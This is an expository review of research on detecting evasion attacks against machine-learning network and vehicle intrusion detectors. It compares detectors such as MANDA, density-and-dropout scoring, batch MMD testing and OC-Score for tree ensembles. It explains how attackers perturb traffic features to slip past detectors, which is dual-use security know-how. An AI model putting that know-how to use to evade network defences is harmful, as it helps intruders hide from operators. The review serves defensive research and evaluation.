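# Real-time detection of evasion attacks on machine-learning intrusion detection systems

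## Intrusion detectors that learn, and how attackers evade them

An intrusion detection system (IDS) monitors a computer network or a single machine for signs of attack and raises an alert when it finds them. The first systems compared traffic with signatures, which are patterns that analysts wrote from known attacks. Signatures work well on known attacks but miss new ones, and they are of little use against encrypted content. Many systems therefore include an intrusion model, a machine-learning model trained on examples to label traffic as benign or malicious.

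In 2013 researchers found that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make an accurate machine-learning model misclassify it. Models that classify network traffic turned out to have the same flaw. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters malicious traffic at run time so that the intrusion model labels it benign while the attack still works. Defenders can train the model to withstand such changes. They can also add an evasion detector, a second check that decides while the system runs whether someone has altered an input to fool the model.

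### From packet to alert

Suppose an infected office computer contacts an outside server for instructions. *MANDA*, a paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues on one such evasion detector, describes what usually happens to the packets. A monitor on the inner side of the firewall reads the traffic in read-only mode. A feature extractor turns the packets into a vector of numbers, which the trained model scores. If the score points to an attack, an alert goes to a management server, where a person decides how to respond. The IDS does not delay traffic in this setup, but some organisations connect it to equipment that blocks whatever the model flags, and then slow checks can delay traffic.

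The feature extractor discards most of the information in the traffic. It groups the packets that belong to one conversation into a flow and keeps only summary figures, such as the flow's duration, the number of bytes sent each way, and the time between packets. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that reading the full content of every packet takes a great deal of computation and fails on encrypted traffic, whereas flow statistics need little storage and do not expose what people wrote to each other. CICIDS2017, a public dataset that much of this research uses, has 78 features per flow. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, had 123 on a related dataset after turning categories such as the application protocol into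 columns of zeros and ones. The model cannot distinguish between two different conversations that have the same feature values, and an attacker can exploit this.

Intrusion models learn in two main ways. A supervised model trains on flows labelled benign or malicious and returns a probability for each class. An anomaly model trains only on ordinary traffic and flags whatever departs from it. The usual anomaly model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs benign traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score, and traffic is flagged when its error exceeds a chosen threshold. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) aims to protect an autoencoder whose threshold is the 95th percentile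 of the errors on benign training data, so by construction one in twenty benign training samples is flagged. An anomaly model can detect attacks that nobody has labelled yet, but it also flags harmless changes in traffic, such as those caused by new software, new staff or public holidays.

To evade a supervised model, an attacker must alter a flow so that it crosses the boundary between two classes, whereas evading an autoencoder means lowering the flow's reconstruction error below a threshold.

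Most published work concerns network detectors like those just described. A host-based detector runs on one computer and reads its logs and the requests that programs make to the operating system. An in-vehicle detector reads the short messages that a car's control units exchange over its internal wiring, many of them at fixed intervals. An intruder can alter different things in each setting, so a result from one may not apply to another.

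### Altering a vector and altering a packet

The intrusion model gives a malicious flow with feature vector $x$ the label $c(x)$. The attacker wants an altered vector $x' = x + \eta$ for which $c(x')$ is benign. The change $\eta$ must be small so that the altered traffic still carries out the attack.

When an attacker alters an image, the pixels they change are the numbers that the model receives. Network traffic has both a feature space, which consists of the vectors that reach the model, and a problem space, which consists of the packets that a machine can actually send. Apruzzese and colleagues use the duration of a connection as their example. Lengthening it in feature space means overwriting one number, but in problem space somebody has to rewrite the malware so that it pauses between messages, and the pauses then change other features too.

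Often, no real packets could produce an altered feature vector. Some vectors contain impossible values. The systematic review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) notes that a standard attack from image research puts fractions into features that can only be zero or one. Other vectors combine values that are possible separately but not together. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) points out that a flow cannot last longer while the gaps between its packets shrink in both directions. It adds that some features, such as the number of bytes coming back, depend on the machine at the other end, which the attacker may not control.

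Even a representation designed to be turned back into packets loses some information in the process. Bunzel and Siwakoti worked with PANDA, a published attack framework that encodes packets as a greyscale image that can be converted back. When they saved the altered traffic as an ordinary capture file and read it back, the reconstruction error returned almost to that of the unaltered attack. Timestamps in such a file must be whole microseconds and cannot go backwards, and rounding them to fit undid most of the alteration.

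Researchers have known about this gap for years. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* stated that little attention had gone to whether such examples could be used in an end-to-end attack. In the survey by Apruzzese and colleagues, which covers work up to March 2021, only five of 39 entries alter traffic in the problem space. Feature-space testing continues in more recent work. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) calls it a standard protocol but acknowledges that not every altered vector corresponds to a flow. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves each malicious flow towards the average benign flow and acknowledges a similar limitation. At full strength, that test moves every malicious flow to the same point, regardless of the original attack.

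Feature-space tests measure how easily a model's output changes, but they may be too easy for an evasion detector. A simple check can catch a flow whose yes-or-no flag is 0.3, and Wang and colleagues observe that basic filtering rules would remove vectors whose features contradict one another. A detector may achieve a high detection rate on such vectors only because they are impossible.

### What the attacker knows, and the standard test attacks

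Papers classify attackers by how much they know about the intrusion detection model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with a small change in each feature. A black-box attacker knows neither, and either submits traffic and watches the result or trains a substitute model and relies on transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool another. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, but definitions vary. For Wang and colleagues, the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights; for Apruzzese and colleagues, the attacker may know a few of the features; for Bunzel and Siwakoti, the attacker knows the type of model and all its input features, and can collect benign traffic to train a substitute. elShehaby and Matrawy object that many papers call an attack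 "black-box" but assume the attacker knows the feature set. The assumptions stated in a paper are therefore a safer guide to what the attacker knows than the label it uses.

A few test attacks, all from image research, recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that moves every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the model's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the original. Many papers instead use projected gradient descent (PGD), which is nearly the same but starts from a random point. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest overall change that still flips the label. FGSM leaves an even shift across every feature it is allowed to change, while a Carlini-Wagner flow tends to end up just across the model's decision boundary.

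Wang and colleagues measured how these attacks affect a small neural network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The network separated denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target until it stops responding, from normal traffic in NSL-KDD, a dataset of connection records with 41 fields each. They kept the features that an attack needs to work, such as the protocol, fixed and let each remaining numerical feature change by at most a set share $p$ of its range $R_i$, so that $|x'_i - x_i| \le p R_i$. They also capped the overall change and made related features change together. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent.

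| Largest change to a permitted feature | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean data) | 90.64 | 90.64 | 90.64 |
| 1% of its range | 84.48 | 83.84 | 77.02 |
| 5% of its range | 64.27 | 59.48 | 42.68 |
| 10% of its range | 56.63 | 52.79 | 34.51 |
| no restriction | 2.42 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

At a limit of 5%, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy from 90.64% to 42.68%, which is worse than guessing at random between two labels. Without restrictions (bottom row), the same attack reduced accuracy to zero with a smaller overall change (a distance of 0.96, compared with 1.58 under the 5% limit). The rules of networking therefore protect the model, but not nearly enough in this test.

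These figures need careful interpretation because the attacker was white-box and the experiments disguised benign traffic as malicious as well as the reverse. The drop in accuracy therefore includes false alarms as well as missed intrusions. NSL-KDD is also a revision of KDD99, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe as outdated and widely deprecated. Wang and colleagues refer to problem-space attacks, but they altered records under constraints, not the traffic itself, and they acknowledge that an example can satisfy every constraint and still be invalid as traffic.

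### Adding a second check

An evasion detector can run before, after, or alongside the intrusion model. Wang and colleagues put theirs before the model so that it rejects altered inputs before the model acts on them, although the order isn't strict because the detector has to run the intrusion model to compute its own scores. Bunzel and Siwakoti describe the other two arrangements. In sequence, the system blocks flows that the intrusion model labels malicious and sends only those labeled benign to the evasion detector. In parallel, both examine all traffic, which passes as benign only if they agree.

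Placing the detector after the model suits evasion in the strict sense, because a successful evasion always ends in a benign label. The detector also does not need to check traffic that has already raised an alarm. However, it will miss an attacker who disguises harmless traffic as malicious to flood security staff with alerts. A detector placed before the model or in parallel with it could catch this attack.

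Two rates describe how well an evasion detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial flows that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean flows that it flags. An adversarial flow is a traffic record that someone has altered to fool the intrusion detection model, and a clean flow is any other record, whether benign or malicious. If the detector flags 950 of 1,000 adversarial flows and 200 of 10,000 clean ones, its true-positive rate is 95% and its false-positive rate is 2%.

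"Positive" therefore means different things for the evasion detector and the intrusion model. An undisguised port scan is a positive for the intrusion model but a negative for the evasion detector. If the evasion detector flags the scan, that counts as a false positive, even though the scan deserved an alarm. Papers also differ in what they count as a negative. Wang and colleagues include unaltered attacks among their clean examples, while Bunzel and Siwakoti define the true negative rate as the share of benign windows left unflagged.

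### How realistic the attacker is

Apruzzese and colleagues examined whether an attacker could carry out an evasion attack on a working network by asking what the attacker must know and control. Their attacker already has a foothold on at least one machine inside the network and wants to stay unnoticed. They consider five things this attacker might have power over: the training data, the trained model, the feature set, feedback from the detector, and the level at which changes take place.

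An intruder is unlikely to get access to the training data. An organisation that builds its own detector keeps the data on a well-guarded machine, and a commercial vendor keeps it on a different network. An intruder could send odd traffic in the hope that it enters the next round of training, but could not tell whether it had. The trained model is just as hard to reach, and anyone who did gain control of the detection system would have simpler ways to cause harm than making small changes to feature values.

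Most network detectors use similar flow statistics as features, so a competent attacker can guess some of them. Apruzzese and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to know either all of the features or none of them.

Much of the black-box literature assumes feedback that a real attacker would struggle to get. Each trial sends more suspicious traffic into a network that has other defences, and the detector's verdict appears on an administrator's console, where the attacker cannot see it. However, if the system blocks traffic automatically, the attacker can observe which connections get through. An attacker who finds out which commercial product the target uses can also buy a copy and experiment in private, though the copy may not have the target's settings. Attackers can change the packets they send, but to edit the feature vector directly they would need control of the component that computes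 it.

The remaining type of attacker alters real packets and knows some of the features the detector uses, but gets no feedback from the detector and has never seen its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this the most realistic case, within reach of attackers of average skill. They cite a 2019 experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward in which an attacker of roughly this kind still reduced detection rates from 99.9% to 70%.

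elShehaby and Matrawy are more sceptical, as the title of their paper announces. Reviewing work from 2022 onwards, they find three kinds of attack that might be practical, and a catch in each. Blind changes to traffic can make it easier to detect. Inferring the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times is slow and unreliable. The study that relied on a substitute model assumed access to half of the target's training data, which is hardly black-box.

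They also tested whether a model that keeps changing is harder to fool. They retrained three intrusion models daily on a public dataset, without using any altered examples, and attacked each day's model with gradients from the first day's. The attack badly degraded all three models on the first day, but after one retraining, every model stayed above 90% accuracy on the second day. This suggests that some published attacks would soon stop working against models that are regularly retrained. However, the experiment covers only three days of one dataset, and the result depends on the attacker's knowledge being out of date. They also acknowledge that retraining can leave old evasions working or open new ones.

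Researchers still test against white-box attackers. elShehaby and Matrawy call their threat model deliberately generous, reasoning that a defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything should also hold against one who knows less. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* states that it must. That claim is a little too strong, because a model that merely obscures its gradient can defeat an attack that needs the gradient and still fall to one that doesn't.

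The argument is even weaker for evasion detectors. Many of them look for signs of a finely optimised change, such as a flow that lies just across the decision boundary. An attacker who pads packets by guesswork may leave no such signs. A high true-positive rate against Carlini-Wagner flows therefore does not guarantee a high rate against the less capable attacker whom Apruzzese and colleagues think most likely, or against an adaptive attacker who knows about the evasion detector and plans for it.

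Few attacks on learned intrusion detectors in the field have been documented. The closest example Apruzzese and colleagues give is an attack on the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, in which researchers lowered a web page's malicious score from 0.99 to 0.45. That detector runs on the user's computer and answers unlimited queries, unlike a network IDS. In a separate study with industry partners, Apruzzese and other co-authors could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. As of May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy knew of no concrete evidence that anyone had done so to evade an intrusion detector in the field. Evasion may be more common than the record suggests, because a successful attack raises no alert, and an investigator who later finds slow or padded traffic has little reason to record it as an attack on a model.

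## Comparing a flow with known traffic and with the decision boundary

An evasion detector has to find a trace that the attacker's changes leave in the flow. The altered flow may still resemble known attacks. If an attacker stretches the timing of a denial-of-service flood until the intrusion model classifies it as benign, the flood may still look more like other floods than like ordinary browsing. Altered flows also often end up just beyond the decision boundary, where few clean flows lie, because attackers usually change traffic as little as they can.

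MANDA compares a flow with both known traffic and the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2021 and published a longer journal version in 2023. They treat benign and malicious traffic as two clusters, or manifolds, in feature space. If the clusters are well separated, an altered attack that still works should lie in or near the malicious cluster even though the model labels it benign. If the clusters touch or overlap, a flow's resemblance to one of them is weak evidence, but Wang and colleagues argue that with an accurate model the altered flow must then lie very close to the boundary. MANDA uses its manifold test for the first case and its boundary test for the second.

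### MANDA's two scores

The manifold test starts with a class estimate $p$ that does not come from the intrusion model. A separate method spreads labels from known flows to unlabelled ones, so that flows close together tend to get the same label, and so do flows that a chain of neighbours connects. The intrusion model supplies its own estimate, $q$. Both are lists of class probabilities, and the first score measures how far they disagree:

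$$s_1 = \|p\| + \|q\| - \|p+q\|$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector, and each vector lists the probability of "benign" first and "malicious" second. For an altered attack, the neighbours might give $p = (0.1, 0.9)$ and the fooled model $q = (0.9, 0.1)$. Each vector has length 0.906, and their sum, $(1, 1)$, has length 1.414, so the score is $0.906 + 0.906 - 1.414 \approx 0.40$. Two equal vectors score 0 because they point the same way, which makes the length of their sum equal to the sum of their lengths. In the overlapping case, the neighbours are undecided, with $p = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the score drops to about 0.09 even though the model is just as wrong as before, which is why a second test is needed.

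The boundary test adds small random noise to the flow's features $N$ times and runs the intrusion model on each noisy copy. If $p_i$ is the model's output for copy $i$, the second score is

$$s_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|p_i\| - \frac{1}{N}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\right\|$$

Far from the boundary, the noise hardly changes the output, and the score stays near 0. If half of the copies give $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the other half give $(0.1, 0.9)$, the score is about 0.20. If the two halves instead give $(0.55, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.55)$, the label changes just as often, but the score is only 0.004. The test therefore works best on a model whose confidence changes steeply at the boundary.

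Either test can work alone, in which case Wang and colleagues set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean flows, which requires no adversarial examples. To combine the tests, they generate adversarial flows from the training data, compute both scores for these and for clean flows, and train a logistic regression on the results. This simple model weights the two scores and returns a probability that the flow is adversarial. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for needing many adversarial examples. The combined version of MANDA needs some too, although a model with only two inputs can memorise little about particular attacks.

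The manifold test can also flag the intrusion model's ordinary mistakes. If the model labels an unaltered attack "benign", the neighbours may still indicate "malicious", as in an evasion. The resulting alert counts as a false positive, although it points to a real intrusion. Wang and colleagues assume an accurate model for this reason, but theirs mislabelled more than 9% of unaltered records on NSL-KDD.

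### Density around the predicted class

The main rival in Wang and colleagues' tests came from image recognition. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed to check how crowded the region around an input is with training examples of the class that the model has just predicted. For an input $x$ with predicted class $t$, they compute

$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

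where $X_t$ holds the training examples of class $t$ and $\phi$ is the activity of the network's last hidden layer. Every training example near the input adds almost 1 to the sum, and distant ones add almost nothing. A low total means that the input does not resemble the class to which the model assigned it. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how near counts as near. If it is too small, the estimate has gaps between the training examples; if it is too large, it blurs real differences away.

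MANDA's manifold test checks whether a flow matches another class better than the predicted one. A density estimate measures only how well the flow fits the predicted class, so it can flag an input that doesn't resemble any known class.

Feinman and colleagues distinguish three places where an altered input can end up. It may lie far from the predicted class, where density is low and detection is easy. It may lie close to that class but far from the boundary, in a small pocket where the model is wrong, or it may lie close to both the class and the boundary. Density is a poor guide in the last two cases, so they added a measure of uncertainty. They run the network 50 times, randomly switching off some neurons each time (a technique called dropout), and measure how much the output varies. MANDA's boundary test is similar but adds noise to the flow instead of the network.

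A logistic regression again combines the two measures. It reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 on standard image datasets. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Feinman and colleagues counted images with harmless random noise as clean, to check that their detector did not simply flag anything unusual. Wang and colleagues took their clean flows from the unmodified datasets and added no such noise. This omission matters for network traffic because a congested link disturbs packet timing without any attacker.

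### Detection rates on two datasets

On NSL-KDD, Wang and colleagues attacked the same small two-class network as before, with the 5% limit on each permitted feature. They altered only records the network had labelled correctly, and mixed the altered records that fooled it with an equal number of randomly chosen clean records. The table gives true-positive rates (%) at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
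|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold test alone | 94.04 | 98.41 | 98.38 |
| Boundary test alone | 17.27 | 27.91 | 71.00 |
| MANDA (both tests) | 92.88 | 98.04 | 95.93 |
| Density and dropout | 12.60 | 14.78 | 28.07 |

The paper's introduction reports a true-positive rate of 98.41% for MANDA under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the results table lists 95.93%. In the table, 98.41% appears only for the manifold test alone under BIM. The conference and journal versions contain the same mismatch. Wang and colleagues also write that MANDA beats the other methods under Carlini-Wagner at a 5% false-positive rate, but in their table the manifold test's detection rate is more than two percentage points higher. On this dataset, adding the boundary test lowered the detection rate for every attack at that false-positive rate.

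Used alone, the boundary test works best against Carlini-Wagner, whose flows stop just past the boundary, and worst against FGSM, whose single step often moves a flow well beyond it.

The large gap in the table between MANDA and the density and dropout detector depends on where Wang and colleagues set the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 15%, the density and dropout detector caught between 96% and 98% of the adversarial flows, close to MANDA's near-perfect score. MANDA still did better throughout, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 against about 0.90.

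For CICIDS2017, they trained an intrusion detection model that also classifies the type of attack. It was 98.2% accurate on clean traffic. They considered only attacks disguised as benign traffic. This time they fixed the true-positive rate at 95% and reported the percentage of clean flows that each detector flagged.

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold test alone | 9.1 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
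| Boundary test alone | 82.8 | 82.7 | 18.6 |
| MANDA (both tests) | 6.7 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Density and dropout | 41.9 | 43.9 | 65.3 |

Combining the two tests does help here, because the boundary test removed about a quarter to a third of the manifold test's false alarms, even though it is close to useless alone.

The boundary test failed on this dataset because it used one noise level for every pair of classes. Wang and colleagues use two imaginary flows, each 0.8 units from the nearest boundary, to show why no single level suits both. The first lies between classes only 1 unit apart, so it is relatively far from the boundary, while the second lies between classes 100 units apart, so it is relatively very close. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 pushes both flows across, and the detector wrongly flags the first. With a standard deviation of 0.2, neither flow crosses, and the detector misses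 the second.

To check this explanation, they trained separate two-class models for denial-of-service, port scans and distributed denial-of-service on the same dataset. Against FGSM, the boundary test's AUC rose from 0.66 with the multi-class model to between 0.89 and 0.95 with the two-class models. They suggest scaling the noise to the distance between the classes. The journal version's introduction lists this scaling as a contribution, but the reported results use constant noise, and the discussion leaves scaling to future work. An operator whose intrusion model distinguishes between attack types should therefore not rely on the boundary test as published.

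### Testing flows in batches

All these methods score one flow at a time. Khettaf and Bouzar-Benlabiod, in *Defending The Defender*, a preprint from December 2022, begin with a batch instead. Their system, NIDS-Defend, collects ten incoming flows and asks whether they could come from the same source as a reference sample of benign traffic. Grosse and co-authors had proposed this kind of test for adversarial examples in 2017. It searches a family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between the two samples:

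$$\text{MMD}(X_1, X_2) = \sup_{f}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_{1i}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_{2j})\right)$$

Resampling the data thousands of times shows how large a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) chance alone would produce. If chance would very rarely produce a discrepancy as large as the observed one, NIDS-Defend treats the batch as suspicious.

Flagging a batch as suspicious does not identify which flows are responsible. The second stage therefore uses a neural network to classify each flow in the batch as benign, attack or adversarial. The system rejects flows classified as attack or adversarial and passes the rest to the intrusion model. Flows from batches that looked normal skip the second stage.

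The batch test flagged every pure batch from one black-box attack against NSL-KDD and 95.94% of those from another. Khettaf and Bouzar-Benlabiod then mixed adversarial flows with ordinary benign and malicious ones, and report a "true positive rate" of 64.56%, a "false positive rate" of 19.26%, a "true negative rate" of 12.56% and a "false negative rate" of 3.60%. These cannot all be rates in the usual sense, because a true-positive rate and a false-negative rate should add up to 100%. All four add up to 99.98%, so they are almost certainly shares of all batches. On that reading, 68.16% of the batches were adversarial and 31.82% were clean, and the test caught about 95% of the adversarial batches but also flagged about 61% of the clean ones.

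The design may explain much of this. Because the reference sample is benign, a batch with ordinary, unaltered attacks also differs from it, and a batch of unfamiliar but harmless traffic might too. The test detects a difference but does not identify the cause, so the second stage has to separate adversarial flows from ordinary attacks and benign traffic. In the mixed test, it labelled 57.95% of the adversarial flows as adversarial, 14.39% as attacks and 23.83% as benign.

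The three-class network did worst against Carlini-Wagner, labelling 52.20% of those flows as adversarial, compared with 83.51% for an attack that makes larger changes to a few features. *TAD* (2022), which tested trained evasion detectors on NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017, also found Carlini-Wagner the hardest to detect. However, it was the easiest attack for MANDA's boundary test to detect. Tiny alterations are the hardest for a trained network to recognise, but they are also the most likely to leave a flow beside the decision boundary. The two approaches might therefore complement each other, though neither experiment combined them.

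Later work has developed the idea of an adversarial class. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) trained a group of models to sort traffic into normal, attack and adversarial, and a further classifier to name the evasion method. The dataset, NF-UQ-NIDS, combines several sources and covers twenty types of attack. Alatawi generated the adversarial flows against one neural network and tested them on other models. The average share of adversarial flows that passed as normal fell from 0.41 to 0.03. An index that rewards correct labelling and penalises successful evasion reached 0.98, so the system did not simply label everything adversarial. The result applies to attackers who work through a substitute model, and is little evidence of how the three-class system would perform against an attacker who optimises against it directly.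 NIDS-DA (Kumar and co-authors, 2025, cited by Bunzel and Siwakoti) uses deep autoencoders to look for altered flows that keep their malicious function.

### Whether altered attacks stay near their original class

MANDA relies on an altered attack keeping the essential properties of its class. Wang and colleagues argue that a flow that had moved from the malicious cluster into the benign one would be benign and do no harm. This holds if the features capture everything that makes traffic harmful, but flow statistics do not. An attack can therefore keep working while its feature vector moves into the middle of ordinary traffic. The intrusion model would then classify it as benign, matching the labels of its neighbours, so the first score would be close to 0.

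Wang and colleagues say that their experiments confirm the assumption, but the design of the experiments partly guaranteed that result. They limited each feature and the overall change, so no flow could move far from where it began. The high detection rates therefore show only that the manifold test works on small changes.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also tested other kinds of model on flows altered to fool their neural network. One was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each flow according to the most similar known flows. Its accuracy fell from 91% to between 33% and 51%, depending on the attack. If the altered flows had stayed close to known flows of their own class, this classifier should have remained accurate. MANDA's manifold test evidently uses more than the closest known flows, perhaps the chains of neighbours that its label-spreading method follows. That method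 also learns from unlabelled flows. If those included the test set, half of which was adversarial, the altered flows may have made one another easier to detect. This effect would be weaker on a live network, where altered flows are rare.

Feinman and colleagues followed several handwritten digits through an iterative attack and computed the density at every step. The estimate for the correct class fell and the estimate for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the label changed. The altered images therefore left their original class, but they did so in the network's last hidden layer. The network computes its label directly from that layer, so a change of label almost forces a move there. MANDA compares flows by their input features, which may hardly change even when the label does. The two findings are compatible, and they suggest that the choice of space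 matters as much as the choice of score.

*NetDiffuser* (2026) tested both detectors more directly, using three standard gradient-based attacks and versions of those attacks that keep altered flows statistically close to real traffic. The table gives the range of AUC values across the three attacks for a network with one hidden layer.

| Dataset | Density and dropout, standard attacks | MANDA, standard attacks | Density and dropout, flows close to real traffic | MANDA, flows close to real traffic |
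|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.72–0.76 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.54 | 0.86–0.89 |
| CICDDoS2019 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.99 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.92–0.97 |

On standard attacks, the older density method beat MANDA on two of the three datasets, including CICIDS2017, where Wang and colleagues had found the opposite. *NetDiffuser* attributes the reversal to differences in preprocessing, implementation or data handling. Two other differences could also explain it. The retest used a two-class model on CICIDS2017, whereas Wang and colleagues used a multi-class one, and it allowed changes of up to 0.3 per feature, six times their limit if the features ran from 0 to 1. Large changes move a flow into empty regions of the feature space, where a density estimate works best. A ranking of detectors from one paper may therefore not hold for another set-up.

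The last two columns bear on the assumption itself. When the altered flows stayed close to real traffic, the density method did little better than chance on two datasets. MANDA also performed worse, most of all on UNSW-NB15, but kept much of its detection power. Part of its decline may not reflect a weakness in the method, because many of these flows failed to fool the intrusion model, and a failed evasion does not produce the disagreement MANDA tests for.

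MANDA was less convincing as a filter. On UNSW-NB15, the intrusion model still labelled 65.71% of the traffic correctly under one of the attacks that stay close to real traffic. After MANDA removed the flows it flagged as adversarial, accuracy on the remainder was 46.84%. It had removed more flows that the model labelled correctly than flows that the model mislabelled.

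## Detecting evasion of decision-tree ensembles

The detectors described so far mainly protect neural networks, but many intrusion models are ensembles of decision trees. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that tree ensembles often outperform deep neural networks at intrusion detection and are easier for people to interpret. Tree ensembles also need different evasion detectors. Their output stays constant over a range of feature values and then jumps, rather than changing gradually as a neural network's does. Devos, Perini and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, observe that methods that explore the area around the decision boundary therefore work badly on trees. MANDA's boundary test is one such method. Feinman and colleagues' density estimate needs a hidden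 layer, which trees do not have.

Trees do, however, provide an exact record of how they reach each prediction, and an evasion can show up in that record.

### How an ensemble of trees classifies a flow

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a flow, such as whether it lasted less than five seconds. Each result sends the flow down one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds an output value. A single tree tends to be unreliable, so an ensemble combines dozens or hundreds of them.

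In a random forest, the trees grow independently, each on a random sample of the training data. Boosted trees grow one after another, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that the two kinds differ greatly in training but have much in common when they predict. Both add up the values of the leaves that the flow reaches:

$$T(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_{m=1}^{M} T_m(x)\right)$$

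Here $M$ is the number of trees, $T_m(x)$ is the value of the leaf that flow $x$ reaches in tree $m$, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into the final output, such as a probability.

The leaves a flow reaches, one per tree, determine the ensemble's prediction. Each possible list of leaves corresponds to a box in feature space, with a lower and an upper limit on each feature, and all flows in a box get the same output. Some lists are impossible because their leaves have conflicting conditions, such as one requiring a flow to last less than three seconds and another more than four. Even so, the possible lists far outnumber the training examples. For a house-price dataset with eight features and 20,600 examples, Devos and colleagues counted 62,248 possible lists with six boosted trees and 385,214 with eight.

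Most leaf lists thus never occur in training. Devos and colleagues suggest that evasion attacks exploit these unused combinations. A correctly classified benign flow reaches mostly leaves that predict "benign". An attacker alters a few features of a malicious flow so that just enough trees send it to benign leaves to change the result, while the other trees still send it to leaves that are typical of attacks. The ensemble then labels the flow benign, even though no ordinary benign flow has produced that combination of leaves.

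### OC-Score: the distance to the nearest leaf list

Devos and colleagues turned this idea into OC-Score, named after "output configuration", their term for a leaf list. It stores the leaf lists of the training examples that the ensemble classified correctly, in a separate set for each class. For a new flow, it looks only at the set for the class that the ensemble has just predicted, and finds the stored list that differs in the fewest places:

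$$\text{OC-score}(x) = \min_{o' \in R_{\hat{y}}} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[l^{(m)} \neq l'^{(m)}\right]$$

$R_{\hat{y}}$ is the stored set for the predicted class $\hat{y}$, $l^{(m)}$ is the leaf that the new flow reaches in tree $m$, and $l'^{(m)}$ is the corresponding leaf in the stored list $o'$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two leaves differ and 0 if they match. The sum is the Hamming distance, the number of positions where the two lists differ.

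Suppose an ensemble has five trees and each leaf casts one vote. An attacker alters a denial-of-service flood, which then reaches benign leaves in trees 1, 2 and 3 and malicious leaves in trees 4 and 5. The ensemble labels it benign by three votes to two. The table compares the altered flood's leaf numbers with those of four training flows.

| Flow | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Tree 5 | Leaves that differ |
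|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered flood | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Benign flow A | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Benign flow B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Benign flow C | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Malicious flow D | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The closest benign flows differ from the altered flood in three leaves, so its OC-Score is 3. An ordinary browsing flow with the leaves 1, 5, 6, 4 and 6 differs from flow A only in tree 5, so it scores 1. A detector that flags scores above 2 would flag the flood and pass the browsing flow. Malicious flow D is closer to the flood than any benign flow is, but it does not count because the ensemble predicted "benign" for the flood. If the search covered both classes, the flood would score only 2 and the detector would miss it.

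The leaf number is only a label, so leaf 7 is no further from leaf 1 than leaf 2 is. OC-Score also counts a changed leaf the same in every tree, although in boosted trees the early trees often contribute more to the prediction than the late ones.

Devos and colleagues prove that inputs with unlikely leaf lists have higher scores on average than other inputs. The proof assumes that no two tests in the ensemble are identical and that the neighbourhoods of unlikely lists contain few training examples. Using the result to detect evasion also requires assuming that an attacker's changes lead to unlikely lists. Even then, individual evasions can have low scores, because the result holds only on average.

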